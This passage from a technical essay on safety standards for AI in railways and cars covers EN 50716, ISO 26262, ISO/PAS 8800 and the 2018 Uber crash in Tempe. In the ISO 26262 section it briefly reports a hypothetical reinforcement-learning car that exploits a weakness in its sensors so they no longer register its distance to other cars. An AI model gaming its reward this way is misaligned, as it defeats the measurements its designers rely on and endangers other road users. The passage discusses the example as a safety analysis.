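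The argument does not apply to the conventional software around the network. If the function has a SIL, the committee expects developers to write the model and training software according to the standard's relevant requirements. It therefore expects the existing techniques to remain in use, with additions for the training process and its result.

The committee names four problems that it is not confident any technique, existing or under development, can solve:

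- **Training data:** the data must include enough cases to make an unrepresented situation sufficiently unlikely in service.
- **Verification:** the trained software has no visible structure, so static analysis cannot make up for the unknown test coverage.
- **Validation:** developers choose machine learning because it handles cases that nobody specified, and for the same reason they can't easily check that it has learned the right function.
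- **Adversarial attacks and missing causality:** small changes to an input can produce a wrong answer, and the network may rely on patterns that have no causal connection with the task.

A clear specification can ease the first and third problems. The Bureau of Indian Standards text points to existing standards for devices that detect people, which break detection into measurable steps. For instance, a certain number of pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a stated tolerance. Such a requirement applies to any detection technology, including a neural network. It works best where engineers can control the scene, and a crowded platform at night is harder to specify this way.

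Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest evidence of another kind, a certificate of robustness. For a given input x, it guarantees that the network's decision f stays the same for every change δ smaller than some size c:

f(x + δ) = f(x) whenever ‖δ‖ < c

One way to obtain c is to limit how steeply the output can change. Suppose a network reports an obstacle on the track when its output is above 0.5, and its design prevents the output from changing by more than twice any change to the input. If the output for an image is 0.9, it would have to fall by 0.4 to alter the decision, so no input change smaller than 0.2 can alter it. This deals with small disturbances, and the system can hand over to a fallback when c is too low. But if the network wrongly outputs 0.1 for an image with an obstacle, it gets the same certificate of 0.2, because the certificate shows only that the decision is stable.

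The committee makes a strong case that evidence is missing for a trained network, but it does not show that such a network is more dangerous than conventional software. As the previous section explained, traceability does not prove a failure rate for conventional software either, but it lets reviewers find mistakes before an accident and see which requirement each mistake affects. Testing can't demonstrate the failure rate required at SIL 3 or SIL 4, so losing these reviews removes much of the remaining evidence.

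### AI as a development tool

The draft treats AI differently when engineers use it to develop software than when it runs on the train. Under a new sentence, the table with the AI row would not directly apply to support tools or to producing source code and application data. The guidance also covers generative AI, which can write code from a description in ordinary language, derive test cases from requirements, draft documentation and compare test results with expected ones.

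EN 50716 sorts support tools into three classes by what an error in the tool could do. According to a note in the draft, tools in all three classes can include AI. The last column below applies the class definitions to the draft's examples.

| Class | Effect of an error in the tool | Conventional example | Use of generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot reach the executable code | Text editor | Drafting documentation |
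| T2 | Can hide a defect but not create one | Program that measures test coverage | Writing test cases |
| T3 | Can put a defect into the executable code | Compiler | Writing source code |

The class therefore depends on the task, and a single language model could fall into all three on the same project. T1 deserves more caution with a language model than with a text editor, because a model asked to tidy up a requirement may change its meaning. Programmers would then faithfully implement the wrong requirement, and specification errors were already the largest group in HSE's 34 incidents.

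AI tools also make it harder to keep records. The 61508 Association (2023) tells assessors applying IEC 61508 to check that developers keep every tool used to create or test the software under version control and can rebuild earlier releases. Developers can archive a compiler for twenty years, but a language model that runs on a supplier's servers may change without notice or disappear. The draft asks users of such tools to consider recording the versions of models, data sets and outside services, which may require the supplier's cooperation. It also suggests measures such as keeping local copies in case the supplier discontinues the tool.

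For generated code, developers can avoid much of this difficulty by archiving the code itself. They can then rebuild the release with an ordinary compiler, even if the model would write something different today. They still need to know which version of the model wrote the code, so that when they find an error they can look for similar ones in other code it wrote. Developers can rerun archived test cases just as easily, but these do not show which cases the model left out.

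Certification gives limited help in deciding how far to trust a tool's output, even for conventional tools. IEC warned in 2000 that compiler certificates usually cover only conformity with the language standard, not safety, and that no method could prove every part of a tool correct. As an alternative, it described engineers working backwards from the finished machine code and comparing it with the source program. This checks the one translation they will use, so they don't need to validate the compiler for all possible programs. Developers can treat an AI code generator in the same way. They don't need to know how the model works if they can trace each line it produced to a requirement, review it and test it.

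This is also why the committee can accept AI as a tool while advising against it as a safety function. Nabney and colleagues compared training a network with compiling, and the trained parameters with machine code. A compiler starts from source code that people can read, and a language model that writes software produces such code. But training a network never produces a readable version of the function.

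However, the checks must be independent of the model. If a model misreads the door limit of 3 km/h as 3 metres per second (nearly 11 km/h) and also writes the tests, it may repeat the mistake there, and software that releases the doors at 10 km/h will pass. The experiment with 27 versions of one program in the previous section showed that even separate human teams tend to fail on the same inputs. According to the iTeh summary, the draft's guidance on AI tools includes checking of outputs, independence of roles and competence. Reviewers also need enough time, because a model can produce code much faster than a person can trace it to requirements.

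### What a machine-checked proof covers

A mathematical proof can replace part of this checking. Such proofs have been rare because they take so much work. The proof of the seL4 kernel, the central part of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Language models could reduce this work by writing the proofs.

In this approach, someone states a property in mathematical notation, the model writes a proof, and a separate program checks every step. The checker rejects the proof if it contains a reasoning mistake, so users need not trust the model's reasoning, but they must trust the checker and the mathematical description of the programming language or processor. When the model also repairs faults in the program, its changes become part of the executable code, so the model is a T3 tool for that task.

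A proof might show that a program running one task at a time cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which testing could never show. The proof would not cover larger inputs or programs that run several tasks at once, where some of the Therac-25's faults arose. A program that never crashes may also still give wrong answers.

IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods only at SIL 4, but if a model can write the proofs in days, the lower cost could make these methods practical for SIL 2 functions as well. A technical specification from IEC (2024) already gives requirements and guidance for using mathematical and logical techniques to establish exact properties of software.

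A proof can also show that software meets a specification that is itself wrong. In the first section, someone typed 26 bar into a specification instead of 2.6. A program could be proven to open the valve at 26 bar for every possible input, and the vessel would still burst. For the train doors, a proof could show that the software never sends the release signal when the measured speed is above 3 km/h. Engineers who know the train would still have to decide whether 3 km/h is the right limit, and what should happen when the wheels lock during braking and the sensor reads zero while the train is still sliding.

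## A pedestrian detector measured against ISO 26262

Railway engineers could advise against learned safety functions because signalling keeps trains apart without recognising anything in an image. A car that brakes for pedestrians has to tell a person from a lamp post, and nobody has written rules that do this well enough for use on the road. Even methods that are easier to interpret need examples. The deformable part model describes a body as parts joined like a wire frame, but it learns some of that description from training, as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*.

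Car makers also already followed a functional safety standard, ISO 26262, and expected their suppliers to do the same. Anyone who wanted to sell a braking function with a learned detector had to show how it met requirements written for hand-coded software.

### From severity, exposure and controllability to an ASIL

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 for passenger cars. The 2018 edition covers all road vehicles except mopeds and adds guidance on semiconductors. Another revision is under way. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9*, which deals with safety levels, entered ISO's work programme in October 2024.

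Engineers look for hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and rate each one on three scales:

| Scale | Lowest class that counts | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light to moderate injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | E1: the situation is very rare | E4: the situation is common in normal driving |
| Controllability | C1: easy for the driver to control | C3: difficult or impossible to control |

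S3, E4 and C3 together give ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level. Each step down on any one scale lowers the level by one, through C and B to A. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. The three digits add up to 10 for D, 9 for C, 8 for B and 7 for A.

Suppose a self-driving car in a city fails to brake for a pedestrian. The injury may be fatal (S3), city driving is common (E4) and nobody is ready to take over (C3), so the event gets ASIL D. If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, the controllability rating drops to C2 and the event gets ASIL C. A version that works only at walking speed in car parks might get S2, E3 and C2, which gives ASIL A. These ratings involve judgement, so two manufacturers can reach different levels for the same function.

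The level then applies to the safety goal, here "brake for pedestrians", and to every requirement that engineers derive from it. For software, the level determines how strongly the standard recommends each development technique. At ASIL C, for example, the only error-handling technique that the 2011 edition highly recommends is graceful degradation, which means continuing with reduced functions. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends an independent parallel channel.

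### New hazards and new faults

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki searched the ten parts of the standard's 2011 edition for places where a learned component needs different treatment from a programmed one. They found five, one in hazard analysis and four in software development.

The problem in hazard analysis is that drivers change their behaviour in response to the system. People who overestimate an assistance system stop watching the road. The standard can treat this as foreseeable misuse, but Salay and colleagues consider that too simple, because a driver who rarely has to brake also loses skill without misusing anything. The C2 rating in the example above assumed an attentive driver. If the system works so well that drivers stop paying attention, C2 becomes C3 and the same function needs ASIL D.

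ISO 26262 covers only harm from malfunctions, so this kind of harm falls outside it. Salay and colleagues wanted a broader definition of hazard. ISO instead created a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm from a system that works as designed.

Reinforcement learning can also produce odd behaviour. Salay and colleagues imagine a car that is penalised for driving too close to others and learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register the distance. They see no need to change the standard for this, because engineers can trace the behaviour to a fault in the reward.

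Training introduces its own faults, such as a badly chosen network structure, an error in the learning program or a gap in the training images. The result is still a wrong output for some input, as with any faulty program, and Salay and colleagues conclude that the existing failure analysis still applies. That is true of the detector alone, but the analysis of the car must also cover how long a miss lasts. A miss in one image hardly delays the brakes, but the pedestrian may die if the detector misses her in thirty images in a row.

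Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, cite a catalogue of 1,470 hazards that could affect computer vision, which gives a sense of how many causes an analysis may have to consider. They recommend starting work on the learned part when engineers define the vehicle function and its hazards, well before software design.

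### How much of the car may be learned

Engineers can train a network to detect pedestrians and leave the rest to conventional programs. In end-to-end learning, they instead train one network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, without the usual components for finding the lane and planning a path.

ISO 26262 relies on a system being divided into components. It limits their size and requires each one to have a coherent task, so that an assessor can understand a complex system piece by piece. An end-to-end network may develop internal parts that resemble a lane detector, but Salay and colleagues point out that these can change arbitrarily when developers retrain the network with slightly different data. The assessor would then have to analyze the network again. In some cases, training a network end to end also needs exponentially more data than training separate components.

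Such networks can be partly inspected. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes a visualisation method that shows which parts of an image affect the output. Applied to a network trained to steer, it highlighted lanes, road edges and parked vehicles, which are features a driver would want the network to use. But nobody has proven that such pictures show everything the network responds to, and the paper reports that developers use them mainly to improve networks rather than to support a safety assessment. Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging end-to-end learning and assumed in the rest of their analysis that only individual components are learned.

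### Is there a complete specification of "pedestrian"?

Even a single learned component conflicts with an assumption behind the standard, which is that engineers specify the behaviour of each component completely and then check the implementation against it. Spanfelner and colleagues had made this point about driver assistance in 2012. Salay and his co-authors develop it into an argument with four steps:

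1. A car that drives among people has to recognise the categories people use, such as "pedestrian".
2. Psychological research suggests that rules capture such categories only partly, and that people also rely on examples.
3. A complete specification of "pedestrian" may therefore be impossible.
4. A set of training images cannot replace it, because the set is finite and may leave out exactly the rare cases that matter most.

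Salay and Czarnecki instead look for partial specifications, which determine how some inputs are classified and leave the rest to learning. One type is a necessary condition, which every pedestrian must meet, such as being less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. Another is a sufficient condition, which is enough to make something a pedestrian, such as having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture. A single such rule covers an unlimited number of images, which no training set can do.

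Neither rule is strictly true, and Salay and Czarnecki say only that their conditions hold with high likelihood. A performer on stilts can be taller than 8 feet, and the limit is itself a judgement, since it was 9 feet in the 2017 paper. A shop-window mannequin satisfies the sufficient condition but is not a pedestrian. People in wheelchairs and people half hidden behind a parked car do not satisfy it, so the learned part must detect them without the rule's help, although they are among the cases where that help would be most useful.

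They also describe a "grounding problem". A program can check the sufficient condition only if it can find legs, arms and heads in an image, and those body parts are no easier to specify than "pedestrian". The height rule is easier to check because distance sensors can measure height, though the system still has to separate one object from the next.

Another type of partial specification states which changes to an image should not affect the answer. Salay and Czarnecki call such a change an invariant. If F is the detector, I an image and g a change, such as moving everything one pixel to the right, then:

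F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

Taken literally, this rule fails. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, 1,920 one-pixel shifts push everything out of the frame. If no single shift may change the answer, the detector has to give the same answer for an empty frame as for one with a pedestrian in it. The rule needs a restriction, such as "as long as the pedestrian stays fully in view", and checking that requires knowing where the pedestrian is. The example of adding snow has the same weakness, because enough snow hides any pedestrian.

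Although the partial specifications don't work as definitions, they are still useful as checks. Developers can use the snow rule to make new training images from old ones, and software in the car can flag any "pedestrian" that measures four metres.

A requirement can also avoid the word "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki note that "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be specified precisely and programmed conventionally, using radar or laser sensors. All pedestrians are obstacles, so a car that stops for every obstacle also stops for them. This stronger requirement is enough to avoid a collision, but it does not help predict what an obstacle will do next, because it does not distinguish pedestrians, who can change direction, from parked cars.

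Written specifications are often wrong too, as HSE's 34 incidents showed, but a reviewer can read them and question a figure such as 26 bar, whereas no one can tell from a network's parameters that wheelchair users were left out.

### Which software techniques still apply

The software part of the standard lists 75 techniques by the 2017 count and 83 by the 2018 count. Both papers find 34 that concern individual components, and Salay and colleagues conclude that about 40% of these, or roughly 14, do not apply to learned ones at all. The rest either apply directly or need adapting. The 2018 report goes through the 34 group by group:

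| Group | Techniques | What happens with a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Notations for describing the design | 4 | All apply |
| Design principles for code | 10 | Hardly applicable, e.g. "no multiple use of variable names" |
| Verification methods | 8 | Walk-through and inspection need a readable model; control flow and data flow analysis are tied to code; four others are adaptable in principle |
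| Testing methods | 5 | Interface and resource tests apply; requirements-based tests reach as far as the partial specification; fault injection needs adapting; comparing a design model with the code does not apply |
| Ways of deriving test cases | 4 | All apply, given a partial specification |
| Measures of code coverage | 3 | Need substitutes, such as counting which units in the network respond |

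The techniques that still apply mostly look only at the component's inputs and outputs, while those that no longer apply generally require somebody to read code. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state the purpose of each technique instead of its details. For example, the rule on variable names exists to help reviewers understand a program, so the standard could instead ask for accepted ways of making an implementation clearer.

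Salay and Czarnecki also measured how much depends on having a specification and how much on having a readable implementation. They gave each highly recommended technique a weight of 2 and each recommended one a weight of 1, and calculated for each ASIL:

score = total weight of the usable techniques / total weight of all techniques

If a group has three techniques with weights 2, 2 and 1, and one of the heavier ones is unusable, the score is 3/5 = 0.6. Averaged over the four ASILs, the results were:

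| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A neural network that detects pedestrians lacks both. A technique that works for it would have to work in both situations, so its scores can be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

Radlak and colleagues report the 2017 result more favourably, saying that 70% of the highly recommended techniques for components can be used directly or after adaptation. But they object that the analysis never assessed how effective those techniques are against the new kinds of failure. The figures don't reflect effectiveness because they count every usable technique equally, even though an inspection that finds half of all mistakes is more useful than several that find almost none.

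Testing gets harder even where the techniques apply. Developers can remove every error a conventional program makes on known inputs, so they must investigate each failed test. A detector with 99% accuracy fails on 100 of 10,000 test images, and retraining it to correct these errors may create new ones on other images.

### What the 2018 report would add

Salay and Czarnecki propose twelve new requirements and amend several existing ones. Developers would first have to show that they need machine learning. If they can specify the safety requirement completely, they must program it conventionally. Otherwise, they must write the strongest partial specification they can, set requirements for the data, and check that the two together adequately cover the range of inputs. The data must include more examples of riskier situations, because training tends to reduce errors where data are plentiful.

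Several of the requirements concern training. Developers would have to choose the most readable type of model that can do the job, and justify anything less readable in the safety case. They would also have to check that the loss function accounts for safety. For example, if they consider missing a person ten times worse than a false alarm, they can multiply the loss for each miss by ten so that training does more to reduce misses.

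After testing, they would have to find out why the detector passed or failed. If most of the pedestrians in the test images are on zebra crossings, a detector that responds to white stripes will score well but fail on a country road. A related requirement would limit the model to features with a causal connection to the answer. Average brightness, for instance, would be unacceptable even if it correlated well with the presence of pedestrians in the data.

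These demands are sensible, but some require methods that were not ready. A deep network selects its own features, and proving that every one of them is causal is harder than explaining a single answer, which is already difficult. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that many of their requirements are still being researched.

They therefore also describe ways to build a safe system around an unreliable detector. In one, the car uses the learned detector when its confidence is high. When confidence is low, the car instead treats every object under 8 feet as a pedestrian. It then brakes too often, but only in doubtful cases.

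The weak point is the confidence value. Mohseni and colleagues warn that networks can be wrong with high confidence, especially on inputs unlike their training data, and then the fallback never starts. Better confidence estimates take time. One method they describe is to run the network 128 times on each image with random variations and measure how much the answers differ. If each run took 10 milliseconds and they were done one after another, a car at 50 km/h would travel nearly 18 metres before it had the result.

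Salay and colleagues also suggest using several detectors with different models and training data, and treating disagreement as a warning. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians. If they fail independently, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. If half of each detector's misses are shared, for example because the person is wearing dark clothes at night, both miss the same person once in 200 cases. The experiment with 27 versions of one program suggests that engineers should expect shared failures.

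### The chip can follow the existing rules

A network runs on a chip, and chips suffer random hardware failures, such as flipped memory cells and broken connections. ISO 26262 sets three targets for them:

| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric: share of faults that cannot cause the hazardous event on their own | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
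| Latent fault metric: share of the remaining faults that do not stay dangerously hidden | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Rate of the hazardous event due to random hardware failures, per hour | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁸ |

A broken error-correction circuit is a typical hidden fault. It does no harm until a memory cell flips and the value goes uncorrected.

Suppose that the memory holding a detector's parameters suffers one flipped bit per million hours, and that error correction repairs 99% of these:

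- rate of uncorrected flips: 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸ per hour
- single-point fault metric: 1 − 10⁻⁸/10⁻⁶ = 99%

If every uncorrected bit flip could lead to a missed pedestrian, the memory would barely meet the 99% target for ASIL D and would exceed the limit on the failure rate, which also covers the camera and the brake electronics. The engineers would need stronger error correction or evidence that most flips are harmless.

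Many bit flips are harmless. In the usual 32-bit format for decimal numbers, flipping the last bit of a parameter with the value 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, which is too little to affect detection. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm every other value in the network. Some large errors also disappear, because a unit that replaces negative totals with zero will remove an enormous negative number. With 8-bit whole numbers the damage is limited, since flipping even the highest bit changes a value by only half the available range.

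Engineers can measure the effect by fault injection, in which they flip bits on purpose, run the detector on test images and count how often its answer changes. Salay and colleagues list this among the techniques that carry over to neural networks, where testers can break connections or alter parameters at random. If 500 of 10,000 injected flips made the detector miss a pedestrian, the dangerous share would be 5%, give or take about 0.4 percentage points. In the example, the rate of dangerous failures would fall from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which leaves most of the limit for other parts.

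The error correction works the same way whatever the memory contains, but the 5% figure applies only to one trained network and one set of test images. Retraining may make a different set of parameters critical, so the engineers have to repeat the fault injection. Even a chip with no faults will compute the wrong answer if the network never learned to recognise a wheelchair user.

### ISO/PAS 8800: a life cycle for the learned part

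ISO responded to these gaps in December 2024 with *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. It covers AI in series-production vehicles and focuses on machine learning.

ISO/PAS 8800 builds on the existing standards. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of the AI system and extends ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but performance falls short. In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) divide the work into four questions: whether engineers have implemented the specified function correctly (ISO 26262), whether that function is safe enough and whether the system copes with the insufficiencies of its elements (both ISO 21448),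 and whether the AI system's decisions deserve trust (ISO/PAS 8800). Joyce and colleagues, who work for a consultancy that advises on such matters, value ISO/PAS 8800 because it does more than add AI to a conventional process, and they recommend it to other industries as an interim solution.

Hazard analysis stays at the level of the whole vehicle. Engineers refine the resulting safety requirements for the learned component, which includes defining the range of inputs, limiting dangerous errors and setting measurable thresholds. They choose a suitable AI technology and architecture, prepare the data, test the component and analyse its remaining weaknesses. They repeat these steps until the evidence supports an assurance argument, the document's term for the core of a safety case. One annex examines the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another covers identifying software units inside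 a neural network, a difficulty Salay and colleagues had raised about end-to-end systems.

Data sets have a life cycle of their own with seven steps. For a pedestrian detector, they might look like this:

1. **Safety analysis:** engineers find that the images include very few wheelchair users, so the detector may miss them.
2. **Requirements:** they demand a minimum number of such images by day and by night.
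3. **Design:** they decide where, when and with which cameras to record them.
4. **Implementation:** they record and label the images.
5. **Verification:** they check the numbers and labels against the requirements.
6. **Validation:** they check whether the finished set is suitable for its purpose, for instance by comparing it with what cars actually encounter.
7. **Maintenance:** they update it when streets change, for example when electric scooters become common.

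This restores part of the missing trail of documents, because a reviewer can trace a group of images back to a hazard even though they cannot do so with a parameter. But it can take a lot of data. Five lighting conditions, four types of weather, six kinds of pedestrian, five distances and four degrees of concealment make 2,400 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians in a single combination, testers need about 3,000 independent images without a miss. They need about 7.2 million to cover every combination, and neighbouring frames from the same video do not count as independent. The images would still leave out any combination that nobody thought of.

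The life cycle continues after sale. Manufacturers collect data from the road, periodically re-evaluate the assurance argument, and retrain, revalidate and reapprove the model when necessary. In the conventional process, a change to finished software is an exception that requires special control, but Joyce and colleagues expect learned components to change every few months or even weeks.

### What is still missing, and the projects of 2026

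ISO/PAS 8800 does not state how good a pedestrian detector must be. Its introduction explains that AI applications are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project has to make its own argument that the risk is low enough. Two manufacturers can therefore follow the same document and arrive at very different standards of evidence, and an assessor has no figure to use in rejecting the weaker one. The document also excludes specific guidance for AI-based software tools and does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

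The lack of detail is also the main complaint behind a new international project under joint Chinese and American leadership. According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a news report published on 8 September, China's standards authority has approved the project's launch, and experts from Germany, France, Japan and other countries are taking part. The report describes the current standards as general principles without detailed rules for automated driving. The planned standard is meant to cover failure modes, system architecture, data sets, hardware and monitoring during operation. Its promoters have an interest in calling the existing document inadequate, but ISO largely acknowledges the missing detail in its own introduction.

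ISO has several related projects, and it is unclear which one the news report describes because none of the entries names the project's leaders. ISO marked the 2024 document for revision in February 2026, and its entry also shows two abandoned plans for separate parts. In June, work began on two technical reports listed by DIN, the German standards institute, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. In October, ISO registered the first parts of a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define the terms, and Part 2 will set general requirements and the life cycle. Later parts can add rules for particular methods, such as machine learning.

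For the Chinese–American project, Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, has mentioned a limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours of automated driving. Engineers are to divide this allowance among the AI subsystems and driving scenarios. If "incident" means a dangerous failure, the limit is surprisingly lenient, because 10⁻⁴ per hour is ten times the highest rate that SIL 1 permits. It would be more reasonable if it also counted errors that another safeguard catches.

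This target is modest enough for developers to test. By the formula for failure-free running, demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁴ incidents per hour takes about 30,000 hours without an incident, or 300 hours for each of 100 cars. If ten subsystems share the allowance equally, each may cause one incident in 100,000 hours, and the test grows to 3,000 hours per car. That is 125 days of continuous driving. A developer who updates the model every few weeks would replace it before the test ended.

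## The Uber crash in Tempe: harm without a broken part

ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctions, but a car can also kill someone when nothing in it has malfunctioned. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise the car.

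The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the collision from the car's recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists no defect in the brakes, lights, tyres or steering that could have contributed. The driving system logged no sensor failure during the trip, and technicians had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier.

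### The last six seconds

The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software sorted each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path using its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the tracking history. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary.

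| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph / km/h) | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 / 71.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 / 71.8 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 / 72.1 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 / 72.1 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 / 71.9 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
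| 2.6 | 44.6 / 71.8 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 / 71.8 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 / 70.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 / 69.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 / 65.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
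| 0.02 | 39.0 / 62.8 | – | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the emergency because it was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to the woman. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the woman early enough, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and kept losing the evidence that she was crossing. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the central reservation. After 1.7 seconds she had walked roughly 3 metres further and just entered the left lane, which is 4.1 metres wide. At that speed, about 1.8 metres per second, she would reach the car's lane in another 2.3 seconds, while the car was 3.9 seconds away. A straight line through those two positions was enough to predict the collision. Instead, the software repeatedly discarded her earlier positions, and each time it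 had collected a few new ones, it treated her as a vehicle or bicycle that would follow its lane. Even the plan to pass her on the right would have steered the car in the direction she was walking.

Classifying her correctly might not have been enough either. The designers had not programmed the software to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intended to cross the road. It could still predict such a crossing from the pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

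### Two braking systems that did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If the car could then avoid the collision within those two limits, it braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The operator got no signal when the one-second delay began.

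Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. This was a reasonable concern. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not report how many of these followed hard braking.

Besides the delay, the limit on how quickly braking could increase was a problem. At the permitted rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation for the remaining 22 metres suggests that braking without the delay would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to between 50 and 55 km/h. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second. With that limit, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 km/h. An earlier prediction would have helped much more than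 either change.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system active, changing the woman's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the pedestrian function was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy and a bicycle, a standard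 XC90 avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The incompatibility was real, but engineers could solve it. Uber later changed the frequency of its radars, agreed with Volvo on rules for conflicting commands, and left Volvo's braking on during tests.

### The operator as the last safeguard

Uber relied mainly on the operator in emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash.

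Over the whole trip, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. If dangerous situations arise at random moments, she would be looking down in about one in three of them, whereas the mechanical relief valve in the first section failed one in ten times it was needed. The comparison is crude because a driver can recover from a short glance, but it shows that a distracted supervisor provides little protection.

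Telling operators to pay attention was an inadequate remedy. According to the NTSB, research consistently finds that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. Engineers therefore can't treat the driving system and its operator as independent safeguards.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then gave one person both jobs, which let it run more cars. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they checked between April 2017 and February 2018, usually after a report, they found 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones.

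### Sorting the causes

| Type of cause | In Tempe |
|---|---|
| Random hardware failure | None found |
| Systematic failure | The software discarded tracking history at every change of class; Uber switched off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it |
| Functional insufficiency | The software did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle; it had no goal for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk; its hazard detection was not reliable enough for Uber to allow immediate hard braking |
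| Failure of management | One operator per car; little supervision of operators; no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager |

Some of these could go in more than one row. The mistyped 26 bar in the first section was only a systematic failure, because the engineers knew the right pressure and wrote down a different one. But Uber's engineers apparently built the tracking software as they had designed it, so the discarded history could also count as an inadequate specification, which is a functional insufficiency. In practice, the label matters less than whether an analysis covers the problem.

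Engineers searching for broken components would have found nothing to repair, and a calculation based on hardware failure rates would have left out the risk. Checking the software against its specification would also have missed the problem, because the specification had no goal covering a crossing pedestrian. AECL made a similar mistake after the Hamilton overdose when it looked for a faulty switch.

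The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, the woman's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. But the design is a better place to start than the operator when trying to prevent another crash. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, regardless of what the operator was doing.

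### ISO 21448: known and unknown scenarios

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These can lie in the specification, such as the missing goal for pedestrians, or in performance, such as the failure to recognise a pedestrian.

It sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous:

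| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian uses a crosswalk and the car stops | Area 2: a pedestrian crosses elsewhere and engineers know that the car may not predict it |
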